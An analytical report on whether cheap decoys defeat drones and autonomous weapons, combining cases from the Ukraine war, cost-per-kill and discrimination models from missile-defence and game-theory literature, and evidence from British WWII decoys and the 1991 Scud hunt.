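# Cheap decoys against autonomous weapons: evidence on cost, effectiveness and strategy

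## What decoys do and what they have to fool

A military decoy is an object or emitter deployed so that the enemy will mistake it for a real target or weapon. In one case in Ukraine, a Russian reconnaissance crew followed signals that a surveillance satellite had detected and filmed what looked like a Patriot, the American air-defence system that is Ukraine's only protection against Russia's advanced ballistic missiles. One-way attack drones, which explode on reaching their target, struck the radar, and Russian state media celebrated the video as a victory. The next day, a Patriot in the same area shot down a ballistic missile. Russian military bloggers then re-examined the footage and noticed interceptors that seemed to be made of wood, a generator of the wrong type and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreck.

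Alexander and Burlison (2026), two US air-defence officers on a deployment supporting Ukraine, tell this story in *False Targets, Real Survivability*, published on the website of West Point's Modern War Institute. They don't date the incident, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence. It shows that decoys are attractive because the enemy uses real munitions on painted wood and scrap while the real radar keeps working. Whether decoys also work against weapons that recognise targets with software depends on what the decoy has to fool and on what people mean when they say it worked.

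### Decoys and their neighbours

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study for the think tank New America, treats deception as deliberately misleading an enemy into acting in the deceiver's interest. Deception can raise the enemy's uncertainty ("A-type") or lower it by making a wrong answer attractive ("M-type"). Ten launchers in a field, seven of them wooden, would be A-type because the attacker may well know that some are fake and still not know where to aim. The staged Patriot site was M-type because it presented a single convincing target.

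Several other measures often appear under the same heading as decoys, although they work differently:

- Camouflage hides a real object or blends it into its surroundings.
- Jamming drowns a signal in noise, so that the receiver gets nothing usable.
- Spoofing sends a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, such as a false satellite-navigation signal that makes a drone compute the wrong position for itself.
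- An adversarial pattern is a printed or painted design, computed to make image-recognition software err. A person may still see a tank where the software fails to find one.

An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls camouflage, radio discipline and wide dispersion of troops essential but reactive and fallible. They protect a unit only until a sensor detects it. A decoy is still useful then, because it gives the sensor something else to detect.

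Actual equipment mixes these categories. *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (Knight, 2024) describes an air-launched decoy, the MALD, that flies more than 500 miles and looks like a US aircraft to an air-defence network. A later version, the MALD-J, also jams radars from close by. Another device, MAGPIE, collects a unit's radio signals and rebroadcasts them so that enemy listeners hear a command post where there is none. This report counts a false signal as a decoy if it makes the enemy believe in a unit or weapon that isn't there, and as spoofing if it makes a receiver miscalculate something, such as its own location.

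### Drawing weapons and drawing interceptors

A decoy on the ground imitates a target to draw an attacker's weapons, as the wooden Patriot did and as inflatable vehicles and false command posts do. A decoy in the air can instead fly with an attack to draw the defender's interceptors, the missiles or small drones that destroy incoming weapons.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives the main current example. Since 2024 Russia has sent foam drones called Gerbera and wooden ones called Parodiya alongside its armed Shahed and Geran drones. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which strengthens its radar echo so that it resembles an armed drone's closely enough for defenders to treat it as a threat. Ukraine has built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to wear down Russian air defences in the same way. Maurin has experience from working in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk,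 but also a commercial interest, since he now runs a company that develops decoys.

An attacker who doubts that a launcher is real can often wait, send another drone or look for a better target, but a defender who doubts that an incoming drone is real has little time, and if they wrongly dismiss it as a decoy, it will explode. Decoys can also be armed. Bulgaria's defence minister said a decoy drone that exploded in his country had carried a significant amount of explosives, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026).

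### The steps of a strike

A strike has five steps: the attacker detects an object, classifies it, decides whether to hit it, guides a weapon onto it and assesses the damage. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* shows how quickly the early steps can follow one another. An American cavalry regiment that copies an adversary's methods picks up a radio emission, validates it, refines the target data and passes them to the units that fire.

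Camouflage, dispersion and radio silence are meant to stop the chain at detection. Jamming can do this too, by blinding a radar or cutting a drone's video link. A decoy, by contrast, works only if it is detected. Concealment and decoys still support each other. Alexander and Burlison report that Ukrainian Patriot units strictly control their emissions, and that this makes their decoys more plausible. If real batteries transmitted all the time, a silent decoy would be easy to identify.

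A decoy's appearance matters during classification. In January 2023 the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division worked with Georgia Tech students on portable dummies of the Bradley fighting vehicle. Knight describes three teams working on the three ways an enemy commonly recognises a Bradley: its look, its heat and its radio transmissions. They were aiming for fidelity, which is how closely a decoy matches the real thing at the wavelengths and distance at which the enemy observes it. Fidelity therefore depends on the observer as well as the decoy. A plywood launcher may work against a grainy video camera at altitude but be useless against a thermal camera.

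Alexander and Burlison call the Ukrainian Patriot decoys "medium fidelity" and explain why that is enough. Air defences threaten high-end surveillance drones, so both sides fly cheaper ones that they can afford to lose, and interference degrades the video from these. Such conditions make it harder for an observer to tell real targets from decoys. Measuring this ability, called discrimination, takes two numbers: how often the observer classes real targets as real, and how often the observer classes decoys as real. The first number is not enough on its own, because a crew that shoots at everything will shoot at every real launcher without discriminating at all.

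Software can now do some of this sorting. Automatic target recognition finds and classifies targets in sensor data, and adversarial patterns attack this step. Ordinary decoys might also deceive the software. Maurin suggests that a false signature could work the first time a system encounters it, but that a system trained on confirmed fakes would learn to label them as fake. Even a rejected fake might use up some of an analyst's attention or the software's capacity. He calls all this a hypothesis that nobody has yet demonstrated in battle.

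The older doctrine and the newer argument differ on the decision step. US doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, aims deception at the thinking of the enemy decision-maker and treats the enemy's sensors as a channel for delivering the story. It also requires the plan to lead to a specific decision, since a false belief is worth little if nobody acts on it. Maurin wants deception to address the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, including its speed. His best example nevertheless involves people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call from the command post, pretending to be in a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, coming out of a bunker there to check, which revealed that the Russians held the trench.

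Both armies have software that puts drone sightings on a live map and offers a commander options, and both claim that a human makes the choice, according to *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. Marina Miron, who researches military AI at King's College London, thinks it is impossible to find out how far that is true. She adds that commanders under time pressure often follow the software's suggestion. When they do, a decoy that fools the classifier will probably fool the commander too.

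The next stage is guidance, where jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and spoofing can push a drone that relies on satellite navigation off course. Some decoys also work at this stage, against missiles already in flight. The BriteCloud, for example, is released from an aircraft like a flare and transmits an electronic imitation of it to lure radar-guided missiles away. Drones can counter a broken link with terminal guidance, which steers them in the last part of flight, often by software. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a machine-vision version. The drone stores an image of the target and stays locked on even if the target moves, so jamming the pilot's link at that stage comes too late.

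A deflected weapon can still do harm. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that Russian drones that lose their target over Kyiv now hit wherever they are (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

Damage assessment, the attacker's estimate of what the strike hit and destroyed, determines whether the deception lasts. Ukrainian teams move the dummy equipment before a strike to suggest a working battery, and they tend it afterwards so that the Russians will trust their own assessment. The tow truck in the video was part of this follow-up, although it later helped to expose the deception. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who argues that Russia also assesses damage in real time from footage that civilians publish.

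### Degrees of autonomy

Weapons differ in how many of these steps a machine performs. With a remotely piloted drone, a person steers by radio or fibre-optic cable and picks the target. With a machine-guided drone, a person picks the target and software flies the final stretch. With a machine-selected strike, people set the area and the type of target, and software picks the particular object. (Many long-range drones simply fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Whatever deceives those has to deceive the planner.)

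Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report, describes a machine-selected strike. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed the destination, but software trained on images was to find the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and killed three civilians. Investigators found no antenna. The onboard computer was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of target to look for.

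That design changes the deceiver's task, because no person is watching who might notice a wooden interceptor or wonder about a generator. But a drone whose software looks for propane tanks may also fly past a well-made Patriot decoy.

By late 2026 both remotely piloted and machine-guided drones were in regular combat use, though as recently as June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War had judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale. At that time one Ukrainian manufacturer complained that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. *«Знайшов – уразив»* (Martyshchenko, 2026), a Radio Svoboda report from October 2026, quoted a user who said that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a box on it before the pilot can see anything. This is one enthusiastic user's account, not a measured detection range, but it is clear enough that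 target recognition was improving.

Drones that select their own targets have also been used in combat, though it is unclear how often armies use them. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten autonomous quadcopters had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a one-off test about two years earlier. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War relayed reports of a Russian drone that selected targets without an operator's approval. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska notes that some Russian designs can also find and select targets, but the Kyiv strike does not by itself demonstrate that capability. McAuliffe writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but considers hundreds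 or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

Many of these weapons are cheap. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone sells for a few hundred dollars, and Kryzhanivska puts a small board that can run such a system at about $100, though a whole drone costs more. The assumption that a cheap decoy defeats a costly autonomous platform therefore needs testing. In the opening case, the expensive item was the radar that the Russians wanted to hit, and they used a group of attack drones on the decoy.

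### Cost, and three meanings of "it worked"

The usual measure of such trades is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends on a move divided by what the other spends to counter it. For a decoy, this is the attacker's spending divided by the defender's, so the result depends on what the defender fires. Maurin puts the cost of the Russian flying decoys at under $10,000 and that of Western surface-to-air interceptors at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $10,000 decoy that draws one $500,000 missile gives a ratio of 0.02, which strongly favors the attacker. If the defender instead uses one Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs $2,500, the ratio is 4, which favors the defender.

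Real calculations are more complicated because a defender may fire two interceptors at one decoy, and some decoys will draw no fire at all. List prices also leave out scarcity, since an army that has run out of a slowly produced missile cannot buy more at that price the same week.

When people say a decoy worked, they may mean that the enemy engaged it, that the enemy spent more on it than its maker did, or that the real target survived or the battle changed. Maurin combines the last two, asking whether the enemy spends more than the deceiver and whether the deception gives the deceiver freedom of action.

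Video shows drones hitting the staged Patriot site, so it clearly passes on engagement. The account gives no price for the dummy or the drones, so we can't judge it on spending. On survival, a Patriot did fire the next day, but the Russians might never have found the real battery even without a decoy. Alexander and Burlison argue that a decoy has served its purpose even if the enemy later sees through it, because it has delayed targeting and given the real unit time to shoot or move. That is plausible, but checking it would require knowing what the Russian crew would have done with the time. Russian officials' claims of up to ten destroyed Patriot systems in 2025, when Ukraine had received seven batteries, suggest mistaken or inflated damage assessments, but they don't show how many real batteries the decoys saved.

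## Models: when a decoy costs the enemy more than its maker

Whether decoys cost the enemy more than their maker on average depends on how many there are, how often the enemy takes them for real and what the enemy fires at them, so a single strike like the one on the wooden Patriot can't settle it. A short formula connects these quantities. Most of the published models that go further come from missile defence and operations research, the mathematics of planning, and need some adapting before they apply to drones.

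### The attacker's cost per kill

Suppose a field contains R real targets and D decoys. An attacker fires one weapon, costing c, at each object it identifies as real. It fires at each real target with probability h and at each decoy with probability f, and a shot at a real target destroys it with probability k.

On average the attacker fires Rh weapons at real targets and Df at decoys, so it spends c(Rh + Df). It destroys Rhk real targets. Dividing the spending by the kills gives:

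cost per real kill = (c/k) × (1 + Df/(Rh))

The first factor, c/k, is the cost of a kill without decoys. The bracketed term is the factor by which decoys multiply that cost.

Suppose a defender has 10 launchers and 30 decoys, with k = 0.8 and h = 0.9. If the attacker can't tell launchers from decoys, f is also 0.9. The attacker fires 9 weapons at launchers and 27 at decoys, so the multiplier is 4. If the attacker discriminates well and engages only 9% of the decoys (f = 0.09), it wastes 2.7 weapons on average and the multiplier drops to 1.3. The defender would then need 300 decoys to bring the multiplier back to 4.

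The multiplier doesn't depend on the price of the weapon, but the money at stake does. Here is the cost per real kill for a $3 million missile and a $1,000 drone (round figures, chosen for the arithmetic):

| Weapon | No decoys | 30 decoys, f = 0.9 | 30 decoys, f = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million missile | $3.75 million | $15 million | $4.9 million |
| $1,000 drone | $1,250 | $5,000 | $1,625 |

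If each of the thirty decoys costs $5,000, together they cost $150,000. An attacker who can't tell them from real targets wastes $81 million on them when using missiles, but only $27,000 when using drones. Each decoy destroyed by a drone is a loss for its maker, because it cost five times as much as the drone, even though the deception worked perfectly. A decoy that survives misses and near misses can waste more than one drone, but it has to waste more than five before its maker comes out ahead.

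The formula assumes that the attacker has enough weapons for every object it takes for real, fires once at each and does not learn as it goes. It also gives only an average. An f of 0.5 could mean that a drone's software mistakes about half of the thirty decoys for real targets in every attack. If all thirty are copies of one inflatable, it could also mean that the software mistakes either all of them or none, with even odds. The average waste is the same in both cases, but the difference matters a lot to a commander planning for a single night.

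The wartime values of h and f are the biggest unknowns. Measuring them requires both the defender's list of real and fake objects and the attacker's list of what it saw and fired at, and each side hides its list from the other.

### Survival when shots are limited

The value of decoys depends on more than cost per kill, because the attacker may not have enough weapons to hit everything. Suppose it has ten shots and aims each at a different object. Without decoys, it destroys 8 of the 10 launchers. With 30 perfect decoys among the launchers, on average it aims only a quarter of its shots at launchers and destroys 2.

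The decoys have then saved six launchers for $150,000, or $25,000 each. If a launcher is worth more than that, the decoys were a good purchase, even if they cost more than the attack because the attacker used $1,000 drones and spent only $10,000.

The attacker can respond by bringing forty drones, which costs another $30,000 and again destroys 8 launchers. (American strategists applied a similar marginal-cost test to missile defence during the Cold War.) So cheap weapons undermine the survival argument too, unless something other than money limits the number of shots, such as a shortage of pilots or a launcher that drives away ten minutes after firing.

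Discrimination reduces the benefit here too. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.09, ten shots at objects that look real destroy about six launchers instead of two. *Effectiveness of Imperfect Decoys* (Hershaft, 1968) gives an early general version of this calculation, in which the survival of real targets depends on how many real targets and decoys there are, how well the enemy can tell them apart and how effective its missiles are.

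The figures of 8 and 2 also assume that no two shots go to the same object. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that the best plan for a single salvo is to spread identical shots as evenly as possible over identical targets. Hong was writing about interceptors and incoming threats, but the same mathematics applies to drones and launchers. If ten pilots each pick a launcher at random, some will pick the same one, and they destroy 5.7 of the ten on average. With 30 decoys in the field, they destroy 1.8. The decoys save about four launchers instead of six because a badly coordinated attacker was already wasting some shots.

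How many decoys should the defender buy? Lü, Yang and Yang (2008), in *Decoy's Operational Jamming Effect*, divide the value of the targets that decoys save by the total cost of targets and decoys, and look for the number of decoys that makes this fraction largest. The best number of decoys per target is

√(p_d / (b × p_f))

where p_d is the chance that the enemy detects a real target, p_f is the chance that it takes a decoy for a target and b is the price of a decoy divided by the price of a target. For a decoy at 0.5% of the target's price, with p_d = 0.5 and p_f = 1, the answer is ten decoys per target. These cut the target's chance of destruction from 50% to about 2.4%. Because of the square root, the price of a decoy has to fall by three quarters before it makes sense to double the number. The peak is also quite flat, and five or twenty decoys per target do almost as well as ten.

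Lü and colleagues assume that any target the enemy attacks is destroyed. They also make a less obvious but more important assumption, that the enemy never responds to decoys by using more weapons. In their equations, the expected number of attacks equals the number of real targets the enemy detects, regardless of how many decoys there are. The assumption is reasonable for a small stock of cruise missiles, but much less so for mass-produced drones.

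### The defender's decision to fire

With decoys in the air, the attacker does the deceiving, and the defender has to decide whether to fire an interceptor at something that may be harmless.

Let p be the probability that an incoming drone is armed, k the probability that the interceptor destroys it and L the damage that the drone will do if it is armed and gets through. Firing prevents damage worth p × k × L on average. If we count only money, the defender should fire when this exceeds the price of the interceptor, or in other words when

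p > interceptor price / (k × L)

With k = 0.8 and L = $10 million, the threshold for a $2,500 interceptor drone is about 0.03%, so the defender should fire even if only one incoming drone in three thousand carries a warhead. For a $4 million missile, the threshold is 50%.

Recognising decoys matters less when the defender has enough cheap interceptors. Suppose a quarter of the drones in a raid are armed, and the defender's radar classes 90% of armed drones and 9% of decoys as armed. By Bayes' rule, a drone classed as armed has a 77% chance of being armed, and one classed as a decoy has a 3.5% chance. A defender who has only $4 million missiles should follow the radar, because firing one is worthwhile only if the chance that the drone is armed is above 50%. A defender with $2,500 interceptors should shoot at both groups.

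L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It depends on where the drone is heading, which the defender may not know, and on how a government values lives, power supply and public confidence. If L is $100 million instead of $10 million, the threshold for the expensive missile falls from 50% to 5%. The value of p can also change, because an enemy can put warheads in some of its decoys, as apparently happened with the drone that exploded in Bulgaria.

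The rule fails when the defender is running out of interceptors. Suppose it has one left and can't get another before the next raid, which has an even chance of including a drone that is certainly armed and heading for a target worth $10 million. Keeping the interceptor is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × $10 million = $4 million. The defender should fire now only if p is above 50%. That threshold is the same whether the interceptor cost $2,500 or $4 million, because the defender can't buy a replacement in time.

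A 1969 paper in the journal Operations Research, *A Duel Involving False Targets*, models a game between an attacker and a defender with a fixed number of weapons. False targets appear at random moments, and the defender classifies some of them as real. The attacker chooses when to strike, and can wait while the defender uses up weapons on false alarms. The solution gives the defender's chance of survival for every combination of weapons and time remaining, and these values determine the best strategy at each moment. In the model, both players know how many weapons the defender has and the rate at which false targets appear. But in an actual air war, each side tries hard to hide its stock, so an attacker may not know when decoys have depleted the defender's weapons.

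### How good discrimination has to be

So far h and f have been given numbers. Engineers who worked on missile defence asked where they come from.

A sensor measures a property of each object, such as its radar echo or heat, and the defender treats every object above a set threshold as a warhead. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, calls the number of these objects the apparent number of warheads. This number, which equals Rh + Df above, is the sum of the warheads that the sensor classifies correctly and the decoys that it mistakes for warheads. Lowering the threshold identifies more of the warheads but also misclassifies more decoys. The defender doesn't fire at warheads below the threshold, so they get through.

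Wilkening sets a demanding standard for the defence, an 80% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of ten. The defence must then stop each warhead with a probability of at least 97.8%, because 0.978 to the tenth power is about 0.8. If detection, tracking and classification together succeed less often than that, no number of interceptors can meet the standard. If they succeed more often, the number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the apparent number of warheads. With two perfect decoys per warhead, the defence faces 30 objects and needs three times as many interceptors as without decoys.

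Wilkening also concludes that a defense with 100 interceptors, firing up to four at each object, could handle 2.5 undetected decoys per warhead. This looks like a mistake, since firing four at each of 35 objects would take 140 interceptors. The figures fit 2.5 objects per warhead, counting the warhead itself.

Wilkening doesn't model costs, and the kill probability he uses as an input can be badly wrong. Designers in the 1990s hoped for 0.80 to 0.85. He puts the Patriot's kill probability against Iraqi missiles in 1991 at between 0.09 and 0.25, possibly lower, partly because the missiles broke up and their fragments acted as accidental decoys.

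Weiner and Rocklin (1994), in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, use one number to describe how well a sensor distinguishes warheads from decoys. I call it K to avoid confusion with the kill probability. They model the measurements of warheads and of decoys as two bell curves of equal width, and K is the distance between the peaks divided by the standard deviation. At K = 0 the curves coincide and the sensor cannot tell warheads from decoys. The values h = 0.9 and f = 0.09 correspond to a K of about 2.6.

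K has a large effect when there are many decoys. *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense* (Cunningham, 1989) uses the Lawrence Livermore laboratory's planning assumptions to calculate how many interceptors a defender would need if each warhead flew in a cloud of 100 objects. The defender fires at the objects in order of how closely they resemble a warhead. To save half of the targets, it needs about 13 interceptors per warhead at K = 2, 2.6 at K = 3 and fewer than one at K = 4. Cunningham calls discrimination "by far the strongest determinant of performance".

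This is because even a small error rate applies to a large number of decoys. If the defender sets the threshold so that mistaking a decoy for a warhead is as likely as mistaking a warhead for a decoy, about sixteen decoys per cloud pass for warheads at K = 2, seven at K = 3 and two at K = 4.

Cunningham's defender has other advantages. Its interceptors work 90% of the time, and it knows each warhead's target and can check the results twice and fire again. Without these checks, it needs 6.6 interceptors per warhead at K = 3, up from 2.6. Wilkening found that checking helps less as decoys multiply, because the defender has to fire again at every decoy that survived the first shot. Cunningham describes the bell curves as "a common assumption for lack of a better one".

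The numbers don't apply to drones. In space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so one missile can release a great many balloons. A decoy drone needs wings and an engine to fly the whole way through the air, so nobody can send a hundred with each armed drone at negligible cost. Even in space, though, decoys take up room that warheads could use. In one of Weiner and Rocklin's examples, a missile force can carry ten warheads, each of which it can swap for ten decoys. Against a defence with only eight perfect interceptors and K = 3, the best attack uses no decoys, because two warheads will get through anyway and each one left behind to make room for decoys is a loss. Decoys become worthwhile when the defence has more interceptors.

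Their model also includes a sensor that can measure only some of the objects in time. Faced with one warhead and ten decoys, a precise sensor that has time for only five measurements does much worse than one with no limit, because the defender has to ignore the remaining objects or fire at them blindly. Using a quick, crude sensor first to screen out the obvious decoys solves part of the problem. These results give some support to Maurin's idea that a decoy can use up the enemy's capacity even if the enemy eventually rejects it.

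The model closest to an autonomous weapon comes from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) describes a munition that sweeps an area once, looking for a single real target among an average of 25 false ones. The munition attacks the first object its software accepts as a target and is destroyed in the attack.

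At the best fixed threshold, the software recognises the real target 72% of the time and mistakes a false target for a real one about 2.5% of the time. That corresponds to a K of about 2.5, nearly as good as the sensor with h = 0.9 and f = 0.09. Even so, the munition attacks the real target in 53.5% of sorties, a false one in 31.8%, and nothing in the rest. Making the software selective enough to keep the chance of attacking a false target to no more than 20% reduces attacks on the real target to 48.3% of sorties. Making it more selective early in the flight than towards the end improves the results by at most 3.4%.

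Kish and colleagues place false targets at random, as if they were lorries and sheds that happen to resemble a launcher, whereas a deceiver would build decoys to fool the weapon's particular software. If such decoys raised the error rate from 2.5% to 9% and nothing else changed, their equation would give the real target a 29% chance of being attacked and a false one a 68% chance. The operators could set a new threshold in response, but only if they knew that the error rate had changed. The model also doesn't let the munition contact a person or return to base, so it fits a one-way attack drone without a radio link better than one with a pilot watching.

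### Opponents who adapt

Most of these calculations hold at least one side's behaviour fixed. Game theory, as in the 1969 duel, lets both sides choose.

Levitin and Hausken (2009), in *False targets efficiency in defense strategy*, model a defender who has one valuable object and divides a limited budget between decoys and protection, such as armour or concrete. The attacker can't tell the decoys from the real object and chooses how many objects to attack. In models of this kind, the chance that an attacked object is destroyed is often T/(T + t), where T is the attacker's effort against the object and t is the defender's effort to protect it.

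A small example shows why the defender should limit the number of decoys. Suppose the attacker has 4 units of effort, the defender has 1, and each decoy takes 0.1 units of the defender's effort. With no decoys, the probability that the object is destroyed is 0.8. With four decoys, the defender has 0.6 units left for protection, the attacker spreads its effort over five objects, and the probability falls to 0.57. A fifth decoy leaves the probability unchanged, and each one after that raises it because the lost protection outweighs the added confusion.

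In Levitin and Hausken's game, both sides are fully rational and know each other's resources, and the decoys are perfect. *Defending a single object against an attacker trying to detect a subset* (Peng, Zhai and Levitin, 2016) relaxes the last assumption. In its model, the attacker can spend part of its budget on intelligence to expose some of the decoys, and the defender can spend on disinformation to protect them. Both sides can then pay to change f in the cost formula.

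A defender could buy more real launchers instead of decoys. *False targets vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) compares the two options for a system of identical units. As real units become more expensive or more vulnerable, the best number of them falls steadily, while the best number of decoys can rise and then fall. More expensive equipment therefore doesn't always call for more decoys.

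The attacker may not need to tell decoys from real targets. In Levitin and Hausken (2011), *Is it wise to protect false targets?*, it first makes a weak attack on everything to destroy the fragile decoys, then spends its remaining resources on whatever is left. In the earlier example of 10 launchers and 30 decoys, if a $1,000 drone can destroy an inflatable but not an armoured launcher, forty drones cost $40,000 and destroy 24 of the decoys. Ten missiles aimed at the 16 remaining objects then destroy 5 launchers on average instead of 2. Sturdier decoys can weaken this tactic, but Levitin and Hausken find that protecting decoys makes it ineffective only when there are few of them and extra effort by the attacker raises its chance of success only gradually. Sturdier decoys also cost more, which weakens the case for using decoys.

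Lin and Washburn (2010) note that there is little mathematical work on decoys in combat. Their report, *The Effect of Decoys in IED Warfare*, written at the US Naval Postgraduate School for the military's Joint IED Defeat Organization, models insurgents who mix fake roadside bombs (improvised explosive devices, or IEDs) with real ones. The fakes do no damage, but patrols lose time clearing them. In the main example, a fake costs a quarter as much as a real bomb, and the insurgents do best by spending half their budget on fakes. This buys just enough fakes to keep the patrols completely busy and raises the model's measure of damage from 0.08 to 0.10. If a fake costs a third as much as a real bomb, the insurgents do best with no fakes.

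A moderate number of fakes is worse than either extreme, because it takes money away from real bombs without overwhelming the patrols. Lin and Washburn chose their inputs arbitrarily, so a quarter and a third aren't general limits. But the same pattern could appear wherever decoys work by using up a fixed capacity, such as the hours of the analysts who check drone video. A few decoys might achieve almost nothing there, in which case a small experiment would be misleading.

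In their report's second model, the government has two watchtowers and too few people to staff both properly. Insurgents stop attacking when they think the risk of detection is high enough, and they can't see from outside whether anyone is on duty. If one tower is always understaffed, they eventually find out. If the staff move back and forth at random times, the understaffed tower can work as a decoy because it is properly staffed at other times. This can deter attacks at both towers, unless being caught does the insurgents little harm and an undetected attack does the government a great deal.

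*Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) models an opponent who expects decoys. Each side prepares one of two actions and gets a signal about what the other is preparing. Suppose an attacker's scouts are right 75% of the time and the attacker can strike whenever it likes, so it wins 75% of the time. The defender now sends decoy signals, half of which replace the scouts' report.

If the attacker suspects nothing, the defender should always send a false signal, which cuts the attacker's chance of winning to 37.5%. An attacker who knew this could do the opposite of what the reports suggested and win 62.5% of the time, so against such an opponent the defender has to send a true signal occasionally. The best mixture is three false signals for each true one, which makes the reports useless to the attacker and reduces its chance of winning to 50%. Kuhle finds that decoys are most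 valuable against an opponent who can force the engagement. This is the case in most drone attacks on launchers.

The game has only two options and equal stakes, decoys cost nothing, and the players know how often decoys replace a true report. Real commanders have to guess this rate, and one who overestimates the number of decoys may not attack real launchers.

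## Surveys of earlier wars and the doctrine drawn from them

After a war, investigators can sometimes compare what the attacker reported hitting with what the defender had on the ground, which neither side could do during the fighting.

### British decoys in the Second World War

In October 1939 the Air Ministry set up a secret department under Colonel John Turner to build decoys for airfields, and later for factories and cities. *Decoy and Deception*, a draft history of the programme by the Royal Air Force's Air Historical Branch, describes the main designs. K sites were daytime dummy airfields with levelled hedges and fake aircraft. Q sites used strings of electric lights in farmland to imitate a working airfield at night. At Starfish sites, crews burned diesel, paraffin and scrap wood during a raid on a nearby city so that later bombers would mistake the fires for the burning target.

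Q sites drew the most attacks. Subtracting the history's running totals from one another gives these figures for each period:

| Period | Night attacks on RAF stations | Attacks on Q sites | Q sites' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 90 | 174 | 66% |
| January–June 1941 | 214 | 148 | 41% |
| July–December 1941 | 56 | 37 | 40% |
| January 1942–May 1944 | 74 | 84 | 53% |

Q sites drew 443 recorded attacks and the real stations 434. According to the Air Historical Branch, many of the aircraft that bombed Q sites had almost certainly set out for towns and other civilian targets, so it rejects the conclusion that the decoys halved the attacks on airfields. A crew that was lost, or that didn't want to face a well-defended target, could bomb an apparent airfield instead. Some of those bombs would have landed in fields anyway. In the German raids that the British tracked, only 24% of the bombs fell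 in the target area.

The decoys' share fell sharply in 1941, even though Turner's department kept adding sites. German crews may have learned to recognise the decoys, or the Luftwaffe may have sent more aircraft against airfields. The counts fit both explanations.

Daytime decoys (K sites) did worse than night decoys (Q sites). By 19 September 1940, K sites had drawn 13 attacks, compared with 27 daylight attacks on the stations they protected. Q sites had drawn 95, compared with 34 night attacks on theirs. A crew flying by day could see where it was and bring back photographs for experts to study. K sites also lacked the buildings that seem to have attracted bombers to the permanent stations. In October 1941 the British recovered a map from a downed German reconnaissance aircraft, which gave them rare direct evidence of which decoys the enemy had identified. It marked half of the remaining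 K sites as decoys.

Four dummy aircraft factories did better than their builders expected. They cost about £30,000 each and drew 23 attacks in total, or about £5,200 per attack, not counting maintenance and crews.

Estimates of the bomb tonnage that decoys drew vary with the sites they cover. Keele University's *First study of its kind sheds new light on Britain's 'forgotten' World War Two decoy sites* gives about 968 tons for 237 Starfish sites. *N Lincs Decoys & Misc Sites in WW2*, from the NLAH Centre, a local heritage centre, gives 1,791 tonnes for Q and Starfish sites together. Either figure is at most a few per cent of the tonnage Germany dropped on Britain. But the heaviest raids came between August 1940 and July 1941, and only 18 Starfish sites were ready by the end of 1940, ten of which had already been bombed.

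The most impressive single result came at Portsmouth in April 1941. According to Pen & Sword's description of its book *Deceiving Hitlers Bombers*, 144 aircraft attacked on the night of 17 April, but only eight bombs fell on the city. The rest fell on or near a decoy and in the sea. The RAF history places the Portsmouth decoy's great success ten days later. The bombs in the sea suggest that poor navigation also helped, since there was no decoy there.

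German decoys also drew bombs. *German Decoy Targets*, in the US wartime bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends*, describes five decoys around a seaport that diverted over a third of a large bomber force. Allied pilots could recognise some other decoys because these lit up just as the aircraft approached.

### The hunt for Scud launchers, 1991

Iraq fired 88 modified Scud ballistic missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from launchers mounted on lorries. Coalition aircrews reported destroying around 80 of these launchers, and American special forces claimed about ten more. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large official study completed in 1993, compared the claims with other evidence. Iraq's mobile launchers probably numbered between the high twenties and the mid-thirties at the start of the war, and 19 are known to have survived. Iraq therefore probably lost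 at most about eight to sixteen launchers from all causes, compared with the roughly 90 claimed.

According to the Survey, as summarised in the Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, most, and possibly all, of the roughly 100 launchers that aircraft reportedly struck were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like launchers to the sensors. United Nations inspectors also found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launcher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

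The UN observers who supervised the destruction of the Iraqi decoys said that even people on the ground couldn't tell the best ones from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards. But nobody knows how many of the false kills were decoys. On 30 January 1991 the US command showed journalists a video of an F-15E strike that had supposedly destroyed at least three launchers. The vehicles were probably commercial fuel trucks rather than decoys.

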